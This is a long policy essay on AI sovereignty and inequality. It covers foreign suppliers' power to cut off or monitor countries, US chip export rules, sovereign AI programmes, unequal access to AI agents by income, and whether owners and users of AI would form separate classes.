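A foreign supplier can also monitor a country without cutting off its service, though this risk gets less attention. A finance ministry that drafts its budget with a foreign model sends its plans to the supplier's computers months before parliament sees them. The contract may forbid the supplier to read or keep the plans, but the ministry has to trust that the supplier will comply and that no government will order it to do otherwise.

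### Why Europe and China built their own satellites

Governments faced a similar choice over satellite navigation. The American armed forces built GPS and for years deliberately degraded the civilian signal, so that a position could be wrong by about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this in May 2000, and civilian receivers immediately became roughly ten times more accurate. But the United States kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis.

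Europe built its own alternative to GPS, Galileo. The EU approved the project in 2002 and opened the first services in 2016, by which time it had committed about €10bn. China completed the worldwide version of its system, BeiDou, in 2020, and Russia revived its old one. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. They think even America's friends duplicated GPS because no assurance from Washington could be fully credible. They expect the problem to be worse with AI because private companies own the technology and also have obligations to shareholders and creditors.

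Galileo is encouraging for supporters of sovereign AI, a state's own programme to control some of the chips, data centres, data or models it relies on. But Galileo was much easier to build. The largest American companies' spending on computing clusters in 2026 would pay for about sixty Galileos. A navigation satellite also does the same job for many years and can serve any number of receivers at no extra cost, which isn't true of an AI model. Phones now combine signals from several navigation systems, so most people got a backup for GPS without doing anything, whereas a government that wants a backup for its AI supplier has to pay for one and keep it working.

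### Two disputes over Microsoft's services

Countries were already arguing about foreign control of ordinary office software before the Fable 5 order. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court and had been in touch with it throughout, but did not deny that Khan had lost access. Even if Microsoft kept serving the court, an American sanction had still cut off an official based in Europe from his email.

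The second dispute began in July 2025, when the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft owns 49%. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services a few days later. Nayara complained that it had paid for its licences and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension, and it sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU, and it restored access after about a week. Being able to sue in its own country probably helped Nayara. The case shows that a supplier operating in many countries may apply one government's sanctions to a customer in a country that never agreed to them.

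### American controls on chips and rented computing

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the restrictions to most of the world in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could import advanced chips without a licence for each sale. Countries under an American arms embargo could import almost none. All other countries, including several unhappy allies, faced a cap on imported computing power. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an exception to the cap for limited amounts. The framework also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time.

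The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce Biden's framework, and had no replacement ready. Under the controls on China, Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could rent them in data centres elsewhere, including in Southeast Asia, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that also formally repealed the framework.

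Under the new rule, anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre in any country needs a licence if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The limit is 12m units of "total processing performance", the agency's measure of a chip's computing power, added up across all the chips involved. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Abu Dhabi's cloud has more than 4,000 chips of a newer type, so a data centre of that size could exceed the limit by renting less than a fifth of its capacity to Chinese companies.

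Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also covers later changes of use. An operator in Jakarta that imported its chips lawfully may need US permission years later to take on a new client.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are especially likely to reach forbidden buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, but the official summary names only the other five. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. A Malaysian company therefore has to wait for a licence to fill its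 data centre, while an exempt American competitor in Malaysia does not. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that a late or refused licence could cost a data centre its revenue and reduce the value of the collateral, so local companies may also find it harder to borrow.

Data centres in Southeast Asia come close to what Dos Santos had in mind. They filled up partly because Chinese companies could not buy American chips at home, and now a decision in Washington may take those tenants away. Their owners had little influence over either event. (The rule may also slow the Chinese developers whose open-weight models other countries use.)

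The rule also gives Washington a better view of who rents computing power abroad, a modest version of Farrell and Newman's panopticon. Exporters must be able to show that a foreign data centre has checked who owns and controls its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. An Indonesian data centre that wants more American chips must therefore tell an American supplier about its clients, and BIS can ask the supplier for that information.

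BIS has a fair argument for the rule, because a ban on selling chips to a company achieves little if the company can rent the same chips in a neighbouring country. The agency will consider each application separately, and it exempted systems that only recommend products or content. Unlike Biden's framework, the rule leaves most countries free to import as many chips as they can afford.

The rule's legal basis is weaker. As with the Fable 5 order, BIS departed from its earlier advice on remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the agency had backed a bill to give it this power. The bill has still not become law. But a foreign operator that challenged the rule in an American court would risk its supply of chips while the court considered the case. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions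 and a worse export-control status, which gives their governments a reason to enforce the rule themselves.

### What sovereign AI programmes control

*Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) counts 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries and the EU as of June 2026, up from one in January 2023. A project qualifies if a government backs it with substantial public money and ties it to national strategy. Most of the projects are small. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed money, and 40% of the countries have only one project.

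When CNAS first published the index in April, about 70% of the projects had disclosed a foreign partner. The share fell to 63% in the August update, because about half of the projects added since January disclosed none. Four-fifths of those with a foreign partner had an American one. The fall may show that governments are becoming more independent, but some of it may only reflect what they have disclosed so far. 1HealthAI, a planned Spanish centre for health research, lists only Spanish and European partners but has not specified whose chips it will use. American chips will be hard to avoid outside China. Nvidia alone supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects in the index.

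Programmes in the UAE, the EU and India differ in what they leave to foreigners:

| Programme | What the government controls | What it still imports |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud (UAE) | Where the computers and data are | Nvidia chips, and a cloud that the American company Oracle runs |
| Adastra2, a national research computer (France, EU) | The machine itself, and who may use it | AMD chips in a Hewlett Packard Enterprise system |
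| IndiaAI Mission | National datasets, and who gets subsidised computing | Advanced chips |

Abu Dhabi's cloud is far more powerful than the French machine but less firmly under its government's control. Government data stays in the emirate, which should satisfy a ministry worried about confidentiality. Keeping the data there offers much less protection against losing the service, because Oracle has to obey American law wherever its computers are. The French machine has only 112 AI processors and cost €25m, but French public bodies own and run it, so it would keep working if American exports stopped.

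India has 11 projects, more than any other country. Lawfare (2026) reports that the IndiaAI Mission spreads its subsidised computing over several providers, which limits the damage if one withdraws. India also has its own models, including Sarvam and Param2. The EU as a whole has more to build on, because it has Mistral, a serious model developer, and ASML, the world's most important maker of chip machinery. It still has to buy the processors its computers run on.

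CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) acknowledges that countries buying American technology decide how to set up their AI systems and which rules govern them. However, the chips, the best models and the underlying cloud services stay under American control. A bigger problem for many AI sovereignty programmes may be that they exist mainly as plans. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that many lack clear funding and technical expertise.

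### Running a model and training one

Many more countries can run a trained model than can train one at the frontier. Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the model needs 2,800 gigabytes of memory, or 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips at 140 gigabytes each. A working system needs more chips to handle users' requests, and serving a whole population would take thousands. But a government could afford a system for its tax office or army. The University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2m for a shared computing centre that aims to serve 100 researchers in its first year and 300 by its third.

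Running its own models also gives a government more time to respond to an export ban. A foreign supplier can cut off access to its models within hours, as happened to Fable 5's users. Chips in a country's own data centre keep working after a ban until they break or become too slow to be useful, which probably takes several years. The country still depends on foreign chips, but it can use that time to look for alternatives or negotiate.

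Even training a large model from scratch can be affordable. SK Telecom led a group that trained A.X K1, a South Korean model with 519 billion parameters, on up to 1,536 H200 chips for about 73 days, or at most 2.7m hours of chip time. At a hypothetical price of $3 an hour, the final training run would have cost about $8m, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. GPT-4 cost an estimated $100m in 2022, and frontier models have become more expensive since.

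The cheaper models are much less capable. CNAS judges that all the sovereign models trained from scratch are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters. They can still do particular jobs well. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, which Switzerland trained itself, and the adapted model now translates confidential documents better than one of Meta's Llama models.

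### Promises of access

Most governments still need someone else's permission to use the newest models. According to ORF Middle East, the White House blocked Anthropic's plan in spring 2026 to extend access to its restricted Mythos model from about 50 organisations to 120. It cited national security and a shortage of computing power. In May a Singaporean minister told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and could not count on early access to later models. Only a few allies, including Britain, could test Mythos at first (Stanciuc, 2026, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*).

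In June, the EU's senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to sign up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. His first request was for guaranteed access to American AI, but he did not get even an informal promise, as Reiners (2026) reports in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*.

Reiners still thinks Europeans worry too much. He argues that if Washington wanted to pressure its allies, it could find better ways than ordering its most profitable companies to turn customers away. This argument is more reassuring for Europe as a whole than for a single small country, and it does not rule out accidents. The June order cut off America's allies, although they do not seem to have been its target.

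Reiners and CNAS both want the United States to reassure its partners, but a promise alone would be easy to break, and the next president might not feel bound by it. A treaty or an act of Congress would be harder to abandon. Published criteria and a notice period would help prevent accidental cutoffs, because officials would have to explain their decision before the service stopped.

In 2007 the United States went beyond promising not to degrade the civilian GPS signal and decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature that had done so. The equivalent for AI would be to store a copy of a model in an ally's own data centre, under the ally's control. Developers would worry about theft, and the United States would lose the ability to recall a model that turned out to be dangerous. The copy would also become outdated, so the ally would need a new one, and new permission,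 every few months.

Leicht suggests that US allies offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for contracts to always supply their best models. To use invented figures, suppose a company spends $10bn on such a data centre, $6bn of it on chips and $4bn on the building and its power supply. If the company breaks its promise, the host country turns off the electricity. The company can ship the chips elsewhere, but it loses the $4bn, so it has a good reason to keep its word unless breaking it would be worth more than that.

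If the American government ordered a company to cut off its host country, the company would legally have to comply, even if it lost money on its investment there. Leicht argues that companies with so much at stake would lobby against any such order. Some evidence supports this. In 2025 the administration relaxed its controls on Nvidia's sales to China, partly for fear of handing the market to the Chinese company Huawei. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing exports of chips like the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that they should be denied (BIS 2026). But the government issued the November rule even though it also costs American companies business.

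A company might reasonably doubt that the host would carry out its threat to turn off the power, since the host would lose the data centre's taxes and jobs, and any local customers would lose their computing. The deal also suits countries with energy to spare, such as those in the Gulf, much better than countries that already have power cuts.

Europe could bargain with ASML's machines, which are harder to replace and which TSMC needs to make the chips that American AI runs on. Before the EU joined Pax Silica, France obtained informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls on such machinery. The EU protected its freedom to sell the machines but did not get access to models in return for joining. In Emerson's terms, it could still make itself more valuable to its supplier, or join with other customers, as it is trying to do with Canada. If each side could withhold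 something the other needed, both would have a reason to keep their promises. Withholding the machines would be expensive for Europe, because ASML would lose sales and Europe buys chips made with them. Most countries have no comparable company, so for them a guarantee would depend mainly on how much Washington wanted to keep them as customers and allies.

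## Unequal use of AI among people and firms

Even if a government secures its country's access to the best AI models, half its people may never use them, while a few have agents working for them around the clock. Agents are AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) sorts such differences into availability, quality and quantity. An agent is available to a person if somebody offers it and the person can afford and operate it. Quality includes the agent's intelligence, speed and reliability, and how much other software it can control. Quantity is the number of agents a person can run.

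Users' skills also matter, because two people with equal access can get very different results. A student limited to a weak model and strict usage caps on a free plan may know exactly what to ask, while an executive with an unlimited budget may use the best model for simple tasks. It therefore helps to measure access, quality, quantity and skill separately.

### Who uses AI at all

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February. They asked whether people ever used chatbots such as ChatGPT, and also whether they owned a smartwatch:

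| Family income | Use chatbots | Have a smartwatch |
|---|---|---|
| Lower (under about $52,000 for a household of three) | 41% | 31% |
| Middle | 49% | 39% |
| Upper (over about $156,000) | 66% | 47% |

Richer people are more likely to use both smartwatches and chatbots, by similar proportions, even though smartwatches cost money and the main chatbots have free versions. Price therefore probably explains little of the income gap in whether people use chatbots at all. Age makes a bigger difference than income, since 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over.

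In a Pew survey, six in ten people who don't use AI chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason. Most said that not knowing how to use chatbots played some part, but fewer than a third called it a major reason. Cost was not among the five reasons Pew offered, so the results don't rule it out. Some people have looked at AI and decided against it, while others may have jobs in which nobody has ever shown them a use for it.

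Estimates of AI use at work depend heavily on how the question is asked. In Pew's survey, 38% of employed adults said they used chatbots for tasks at work. In a survey a month later, about 55% of workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). The Census question covered more kinds of AI than Pew's, and the list may have helped people remember using it. Among those who had used AI in the past week, 31% thought it had saved them one to two hours, and a quarter thought it had saved them less than one.

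Larger firms seem to use AI more, although the evidence is older and contradictory. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites an estimate that roughly 5% of American firms used AI in early 2024 and that these firms employed about 20% of workers. At those rates, the average firm with AI had nearly five times as many employees as the average firm without it. Another 2024 study found no link between firm size and AI use, but it surveyed innovation managers, and firms that have them are not typical.

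In the United States, people in affluent areas use AI more and disadvantaged regions have fallen behind, according to a Washington Post report that the law lecturer Frazier relies on in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (2026). The gap between countries may be narrowing. Sharp and colleagues cite research showing that ChatGPT use grew quickly in low- and middle-income countries, helped by an interface that works in ordinary language.

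### Different services for rich and poor

In March and April 2026 Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked about 5,000 American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. The table shows how many of each service's users lived in high- and low-income households:

| Service | Users in the sample | Household income $100,000 or more | Household income under $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
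| Claude | 201 | 80% | 6% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 590 | 64% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 1,611 | 60% | 17% |
| Grok | 221 | 56% | 22% |
| Google Gemini | 1,105 | 56% | 20% |
| Meta AI | 359 | 37% | 32% |
| All US adults | – | 50% | 24% |

Comparing these shares with the population implies that an adult in a $100,000 household was roughly six times as likely to use Claude as one in a household under $50,000. The ratio was about 1.7 for ChatGPT and about 0.5 for Meta AI. The Claude figure is rough because the sample was small.

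These figures don't prove that poorer people use worse models because they can't afford better ones. Claude, which also has a free version, is popular with programmers, who tend to earn well. Meta AI is built into apps people already have on their phones.

Paying users of an AI service usually get higher limits and often better models than its free users. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reported in July 2026 that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in 18. Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens* estimated from card payments that about 5% of consumers earning over $150,000 paid for AI in early 2026, compared with between 2.4% and 3.7% in each lower income group.

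The share of people who paid had roughly doubled in a year at every income level. That can look like progress or a growing divide, depending on the measure. If 1.5% of a poorer group and 2.5% of a richer group pay, and both shares double, the difference grows from one percentage point to two, but the richer group is still about 1.7 times as likely to pay.

Data on card payments leave out people whose employers pay for their AI. Ipsos (2026) asked 373 people who used AI for work where they got it. Half used a personal subscription or no subscription, a third used a service their employer provided, and 11% used both. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports that people with employer-paid subscriptions were far more likely to use AI for work than people on free plans. Employers presumably buy subscriptions for staff whose work suits AI, so the subscription doesn't explain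 all of that difference. Workers who rely on an employer's subscription also lose access to it when they lose their job.

It is harder to say how much free users lose in practice. Sharp and colleagues say researchers still need to measure the performance gap between free and premium agents, but they think a "good-enough" version may do for most everyday purposes.

### Two budgets for the same model

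Long agent tasks use far more tokens than a conversation, because the agent rereads its instructions and earlier work at every step. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and at each step the agent reads 80,000 tokens and writes 4,000. That makes 8m input tokens and 400,000 output tokens. OpenAI charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Terra, the model it recommends to users of the retired GPT-5 mini. The task therefore costs $8 + $2 = $10. (Discounts for text that the agent rereads could make it cheaper.)

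Ana can spend $20 a month of her own money on AI, and Ben's employer lets him spend $2,000. If a task costs $10, Ana can run it twice a month and Ben can run it 200 times. The same task would cost $250 with a more expensive model, Mythos Preview, at the prices Anthropic charged in April ($25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens). Ben could then run it eight times a month, and Ana could not afford to run it once.

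Ben's 200 tasks are worth less than a hundred times as much as Ana's two. Suppose both have a hard problem that an agent solves in 30% of attempts, and both can recognise the right answer. With two independent attempts, Ana's chance of success is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Ben reaches 97% with ten attempts, and the other 190 add little unless he has other problems to solve. In practice, extra attempts often help less than this because agents built on the same model make similar mistakes. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which adding agents improved results, especially on harder tasks, and others in which the benefits were much smaller when the agents were alike.

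The former telecoms regulator Wheeler warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone won't close the gap. If the price drops to a tenth, Ana can run 20 tasks and Ben 2,000, still a hundred times as many. But Ana's chance of solving her hard problem rises above 99%, and Ben can't do noticeably better. Falling prices can therefore close the gap in results even if the gap in use stays the same, provided Ana and Ben aren't competing with each other.

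Frazier expects the largest companies to pull ahead of smaller ones because they can spend millions on tokens. He cites Microsoft's own estimate that 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, use agents. Sharp and colleagues consider both this outcome and the opposite possible. If capable agents become cheap, a start-up could do work that used to require a large staff, and big firms would lose one of their advantages.

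### When the other side has AI too

Frazier fears a "tokenocracy", in which justice and opportunity go to whoever has the largest AI budget. One of his examples is eviction court, where landlords usually have lawyers and tenants usually don't.

AI could help a tenant argue her case better and still leave her more likely to lose her home, if it helps her landlord more. Suppose each side gets a score for how well it presents its case, and the tenant's chance of winning is her share of the combined score. Without AI, she scores 2 and the landlord scores 6, so her chance is 2/8, or 25%. If AI doubles her score to 4 and triples the landlord's to 18, her chance falls to 4/22, or about 18%.

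AI could just as easily help the tenant more than the landlord. He already has a lawyer, so AI may add little to his case. If it raises his score only from 6 to 8 and the tenant's from 2 to 6, she wins 43% of the time. Judges also have to apply the law, which limits what a bigger budget can do. If the landlord gave too little notice, more computing can't change that, and the tenant mainly needs to know the rule and raise it.

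AI may harm tenants more by making lawsuits cheaper than by improving landlords' arguments. Suppose preparing an eviction case costs a landlord $600 and AI cuts this to $100. Suing over a $400 debt wasn't worthwhile before, but now it is. A tenant whom the landlord would have left alone has to go to court, and she may be worse off than before even with help from a very good free chatbot.

Frazier predicts that AI will soon give an advantage to those who have it, but his evidence mostly concerns lawyers and the quality of AI advice. He cites a finding that legal representation lowers the likelihood of deportation by 35 percentage points. He also cites work by the Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko, in which law professors preferred AI's answers to complex legal questions over their colleagues' 75% of the time. This suggests that a cheap tool could give tenants good advice, although answering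 a question is easier than running a case. Neither finding measures what happens when a landlord and a tenant both use AI. Frazier illustrates that situation with a hypothetical restaurant owner in Laredo, whose free chatbot stops after five exchanges while her landlord's lawyer uses AI against her.

*Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, comes closer to measuring such a contest. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them in four parallel markets. In two of the markets, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Only the deals in one all-Opus market were real, so nobody lost money by having the weaker agent.

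People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so the better model gained sellers about 13% of the price and saved buyers about 12%. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

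The people with weaker agents hardly noticed the disadvantage, and rated their deals just as fair as other people rated theirs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. If this holds in ordinary markets, competition won't do much to fix the problem, because satisfied customers don't switch suppliers.

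The experiment was limited to colleagues trading small items, and it compared the strongest and weakest models of a single developer. The employees could not step in, whereas someone selling a car would probably look at an offer before accepting it. Still, the experiment shows directly that a better agent can gain at the expense of a worse one, which is only an assumption in the court example.

Frazier has the same concern about oversight of AI developers. He argued at a panel, covered in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), that only people with tokens and chips can do the research needed to hold the developers to account. An outside researcher may therefore have to buy tokens from the company she is investigating.

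### Technologies that began with the rich

Asia Times' *Token inequality* (2026) argues that, because computing power is scarce, AI is not following the path of the BlackBerry, email and broadband, which all started with privileged users and then spread.

So far, older AI abilities have mostly become widely available. Over 800 million people use ChatGPT for free each week, and models as capable as GPT-4 have become very cheap to use. Late access can still do lasting harm, as it did in American counties that got electricity late and had fewer people and jobs decades afterwards.

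Agents also differ from phones in that one person can benefit from having many of them, which makes the comparison less reassuring. A rich person gets little from owning a hundred phones, so the gap mattered much less once nearly everyone had one, whereas a hundred agents can do a hundred jobs at once. Sharp and colleagues compare this to directing a workforce, and employing a workforce has never become something nearly everyone can afford.

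Wide use of AI can also leave people exposed to breakdowns and new limits. Those with the fewest alternatives, such as tenants who can't afford a lawyer, are likely to rely on AI most and so to be hurt most. A free plan gives them little protection, because the supplier can usually reduce it at any time.

### Beginners, experts and agents

The best evidence that AI can reduce inequality comes from studies of people at work. Sharp and colleagues cite several, covering customer service, professional writing and programming, in which AI made less experienced workers more productive. A new customer-service worker who sees suggested replies on her screen can answer more like a colleague with years of practice. She reads each suggestion before sending it and finds out within a minute or two whether it helped.

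Users get much less of this feedback from agents that work alone for hours. They have to describe the whole job at the start and judge the result at the end, and experts are usually better at both. Suppose an agent drafts ten contracts overnight and makes a serious mistake in two. A lawyer who reads them will probably find the mistakes, but a shopkeeper may sign all ten. Sharp and colleagues think it is far from clear that beginners would still benefit if agents ran entire workflows. They also cite a field experiment with small-business owners in Kenya, in which even an ordinary AI assistant had uneven effects.

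On the other hand, agents may become easier to direct as they get better at understanding ordinary requests. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for those sellers' higher asking prices, and the model mattered much more than the instructions. But haggling over a bicycle requires little specialist knowledge, and the owner can easily see that $65 is a better price than $38.

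The experiments also studied people who already had the job. Sharp and colleagues cite research on industries exposed to AI in which hiring for junior positions fell while employment of senior workers held steady or grew. Studies of the whole economy found little change, however, and AI may not have caused the fall in hiring. If it did, AI could help beginners who have jobs catch up with their experienced colleagues while reducing the number of beginners who get hired.

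## Whether owners and users of AI would form separate classes

Ben's employer lets him spend a hundred times as much on AI as Ana can afford, but neither of them owns a model. Both rent from the same few companies, so they differ only in how much they can rent. A class division depends on a relationship between people, such as that between landlord and tenant, which unequal spending alone does not create.

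### Three theories of class

Karl Marx defined class by a person's relation to the means of production, such as land, factories and machines. Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, summarises the idea in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022). Workers under capitalism are legally free, but they own nothing they could live on, so they have to sell their labour to an owner, who keeps whatever they produce beyond their wages. In Marx's scheme, a hospital surgeon is a worker and the owner of a small bakery with two assistants is a capitalist, even if the surgeon earns three times as much.

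For the German sociologist Max Weber, people belong to the same class if the property and skills they can sell give them similar chances in the market. A medical student may have less money this year than a warehouse worker, but her chances are much better. If AI lowered the price of medical skills, her class position would fall even though she knew as much as before. Weber also noticed that groups protect a good position by keeping others out, which sociologists call closure. Guilds did this, and licensed professions still do. Anthropic's list of companies allowed to use Mythos looked a little like closure, but the list changed within months, too quickly to create a class.

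The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright also based class on control over other people's work. A factory manager owns no machines but gives orders to those who run them, so Wright placed managers in a "contradictory" position, part boss and part employee. Two people on the same salary can therefore be in different classes if one supervises the other. An AI developer has weaker control over its customers. It can change what its model will do, but it can't tell a translator who uses the model which documents to take on.

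Unlike Marx's workers, who earn wages from the owners of capital, AI users pay the owners for access. A freelance translator who rents a model sells her translations to her own clients, so she is closer to a tenant farmer than to a factory worker. The comparison with Marx's workers gets stronger only if AI also changes conditions for wage earners.

### The argument for a class division

To get from renting a model to belonging to a lower class, one needs five premises:

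1. Most people who work for a living come to need AI.
2. Few people own it.
3. Everyone else can neither do without the owners nor build their own.
4. AI replaces so much labour that refusing to work no longer puts pressure on anybody.
5. Owners pass their position to their children and use it to shape politics.

The Census Bureau found that more than half of American workers had used AI on the job. That doesn't mean they need it, and many save no more than an hour or two a week.

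Competition can make users need AI even when they gain nothing from it. A translator who does 40 pages a week at $30 a page earns $1,200. If AI lets her and other translators do 100 pages each, and the price falls to $12 a page, she still earns $1,200, less the cost of the AI. A colleague who refuses to use it still does 40 pages and earns $480. Both translators now need AI to maintain their income, while their clients benefit from the lower price.

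The best objection is that most jobs don't require workers to compete on how fast AI makes them. A nurse or an electrician may use AI without facing that pressure, and where AI does matter, it is often the employer who needs it. The argument is also in tension with the premise that AI will replace labour, since a translator whom AI has replaced altogether needs an income rather than a model to rent. The argument therefore describes two different situations, and people whose work is no longer needed are much worse off than those who depend on AI to do their work.

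Wright's work helps to explain why. He distinguished exploitation from a harsher relation in which the stronger side has no use for the weaker side's labour. His example was European settlers in North America, who wanted the inhabitants' land and would have been better off if it had been empty. An exploiter, by contrast, needs the exploited to stay alive and working. A company that rents AI to translators would lose their fees if they went out of business, so the translators have some protection that people without work would lack.

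### Shareholders, pension savers and founders

Few companies own frontier models, mainly because training one costs so much, but a company can have millions of owners. Shares in Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta trade publicly, and anyone whose pension is in an index fund probably owns a little of each. On this view, owners and users are not sharply divided, since a teacher who pays for a chatbot can also receive a small share of the profit through a pension.

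People can own a small stake in AI companies through an index fund and still have to work. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of experts by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, includes a comment that the ten largest companies, now mainly AI companies, made up 38% of the S&P 500 index. A teacher who earns $60,000 a year and has $100,000 in a fund that follows the index would then have $38,000 in those ten companies. If their shares doubled, she would gain less than a year's pay. At a return of 5%, her whole fund would bring in $5,000 a year, and she would need $1.2m to replace her salary.

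Most people have less than she does. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel, an economist and a podcaster, give the distribution of publicly traded shares among American households in 2023:

| Households, by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

Traditional pension funds also own shares, but they promise their members a fixed income. If AI shares rise sharply, a retired bus driver with such a pension gets the same cheque, and the employer that guarantees it needs to pay less into the fund.

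Fast-growing companies often stay private until much of their growth is over. Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. They complained at the end of 2025 that an ordinary retirement account could not hold shares in xAI, though the sultan of Oman could. Six months later an ordinary account could hold them, because SpaceX had absorbed xAI and sold shares to the public. But the new shareholders paid a price that valued SpaceX in the trillions, and earlier investors had received any gains before then. OpenAI was still private in December.

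Small shareholders also have little say. An index fund's manager usually votes on behalf of the people who invest in it, and founders may keep shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta with well under a fifth of its shares. The holding-company pyramids of the 1930s similarly gave people control of companies, with even smaller stakes.

Dispersed share ownership is a good objection to the idea that owners and users of AI would form two separate classes. It gives the richest tenth of Americans, including many people with ordinary professional jobs, a real stake in AI companies. But it gives the poorer half almost no stake, and many people outside the United States own no shares at all.

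### Leaving one owner for another

In Marx's account, a worker could quit any particular employer but then had to find another. AI users may be in the same position. Many firms on Vercel's gateway move work between models from month to month, but most of what they pay still goes to the owners of closed models.

Even so, rivalry among owners protects users, because owners who have to keep cutting their prices can't extract much from them. A user can also run an open-weight model, which its developer can't take back. Of the five premises, this one looked the weakest in 2026. It would become stronger if owners kept their best models for themselves or for chosen partners, because other users would then not benefit from price competition over those models.

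### How much of income goes to capital

Workers can put pressure on owners because production stops or suffers when they refuse to work. How long they keep this power depends on how easily machines can replace them, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, s. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, s is about 2. If firms use only 5% more, s is about 0.5.

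In a standard model of production, the share of income that goes to owners of capital is

capital's share = aK^r ÷ (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r), where r = (s − 1)/s.

K and L are the amounts of capital and labour, and a is capital's weight in production. The formula assumes competitive markets, where capital and labour each earn what an extra unit adds to output. If a is 0.35 and K and L both start at 1, capital gets 35% of income. Suppose K then rises to 16 while L stays at 1. If s is 2, r is ½ and 16 to the power of ½ is 4, so capital's share rises to 1.4 ÷ (1.4 + 0.65), or about 68%. If s is 0.5, r is −1 and the share falls to about 3%.

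| | At the start | Sixteen times the machines, s = 0.5 | Sixteen times the machines, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 149 | 420 |
| Wages | 65 | 144 | 133 |
| Income from capital | 35 | 5 | 287 |
| Capital's share | 35% | 3% | 68% |

When work requires both machines and workers, adding machines makes them cheaper and labor more valuable. When machines can do the work alone, their owners' income keeps growing. Wages more than double in both cases, however, so workers' pay can rise even as their share of income falls.

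In the same model, a general strike would cost the owners all their income if s is 0.5, because machines produce nothing without workers. If s is 2, machines can produce without workers. At the start they would produce 12, so the owners' income would drop from 35 to 12, a loss of about 65%. With sixteen times the machines, they would produce 196, and the owners' income would drop from 287 to 196, a loss of about 32%. Owners would then lose about half as large a share of their income as at the start, but they would still want to settle the strike.

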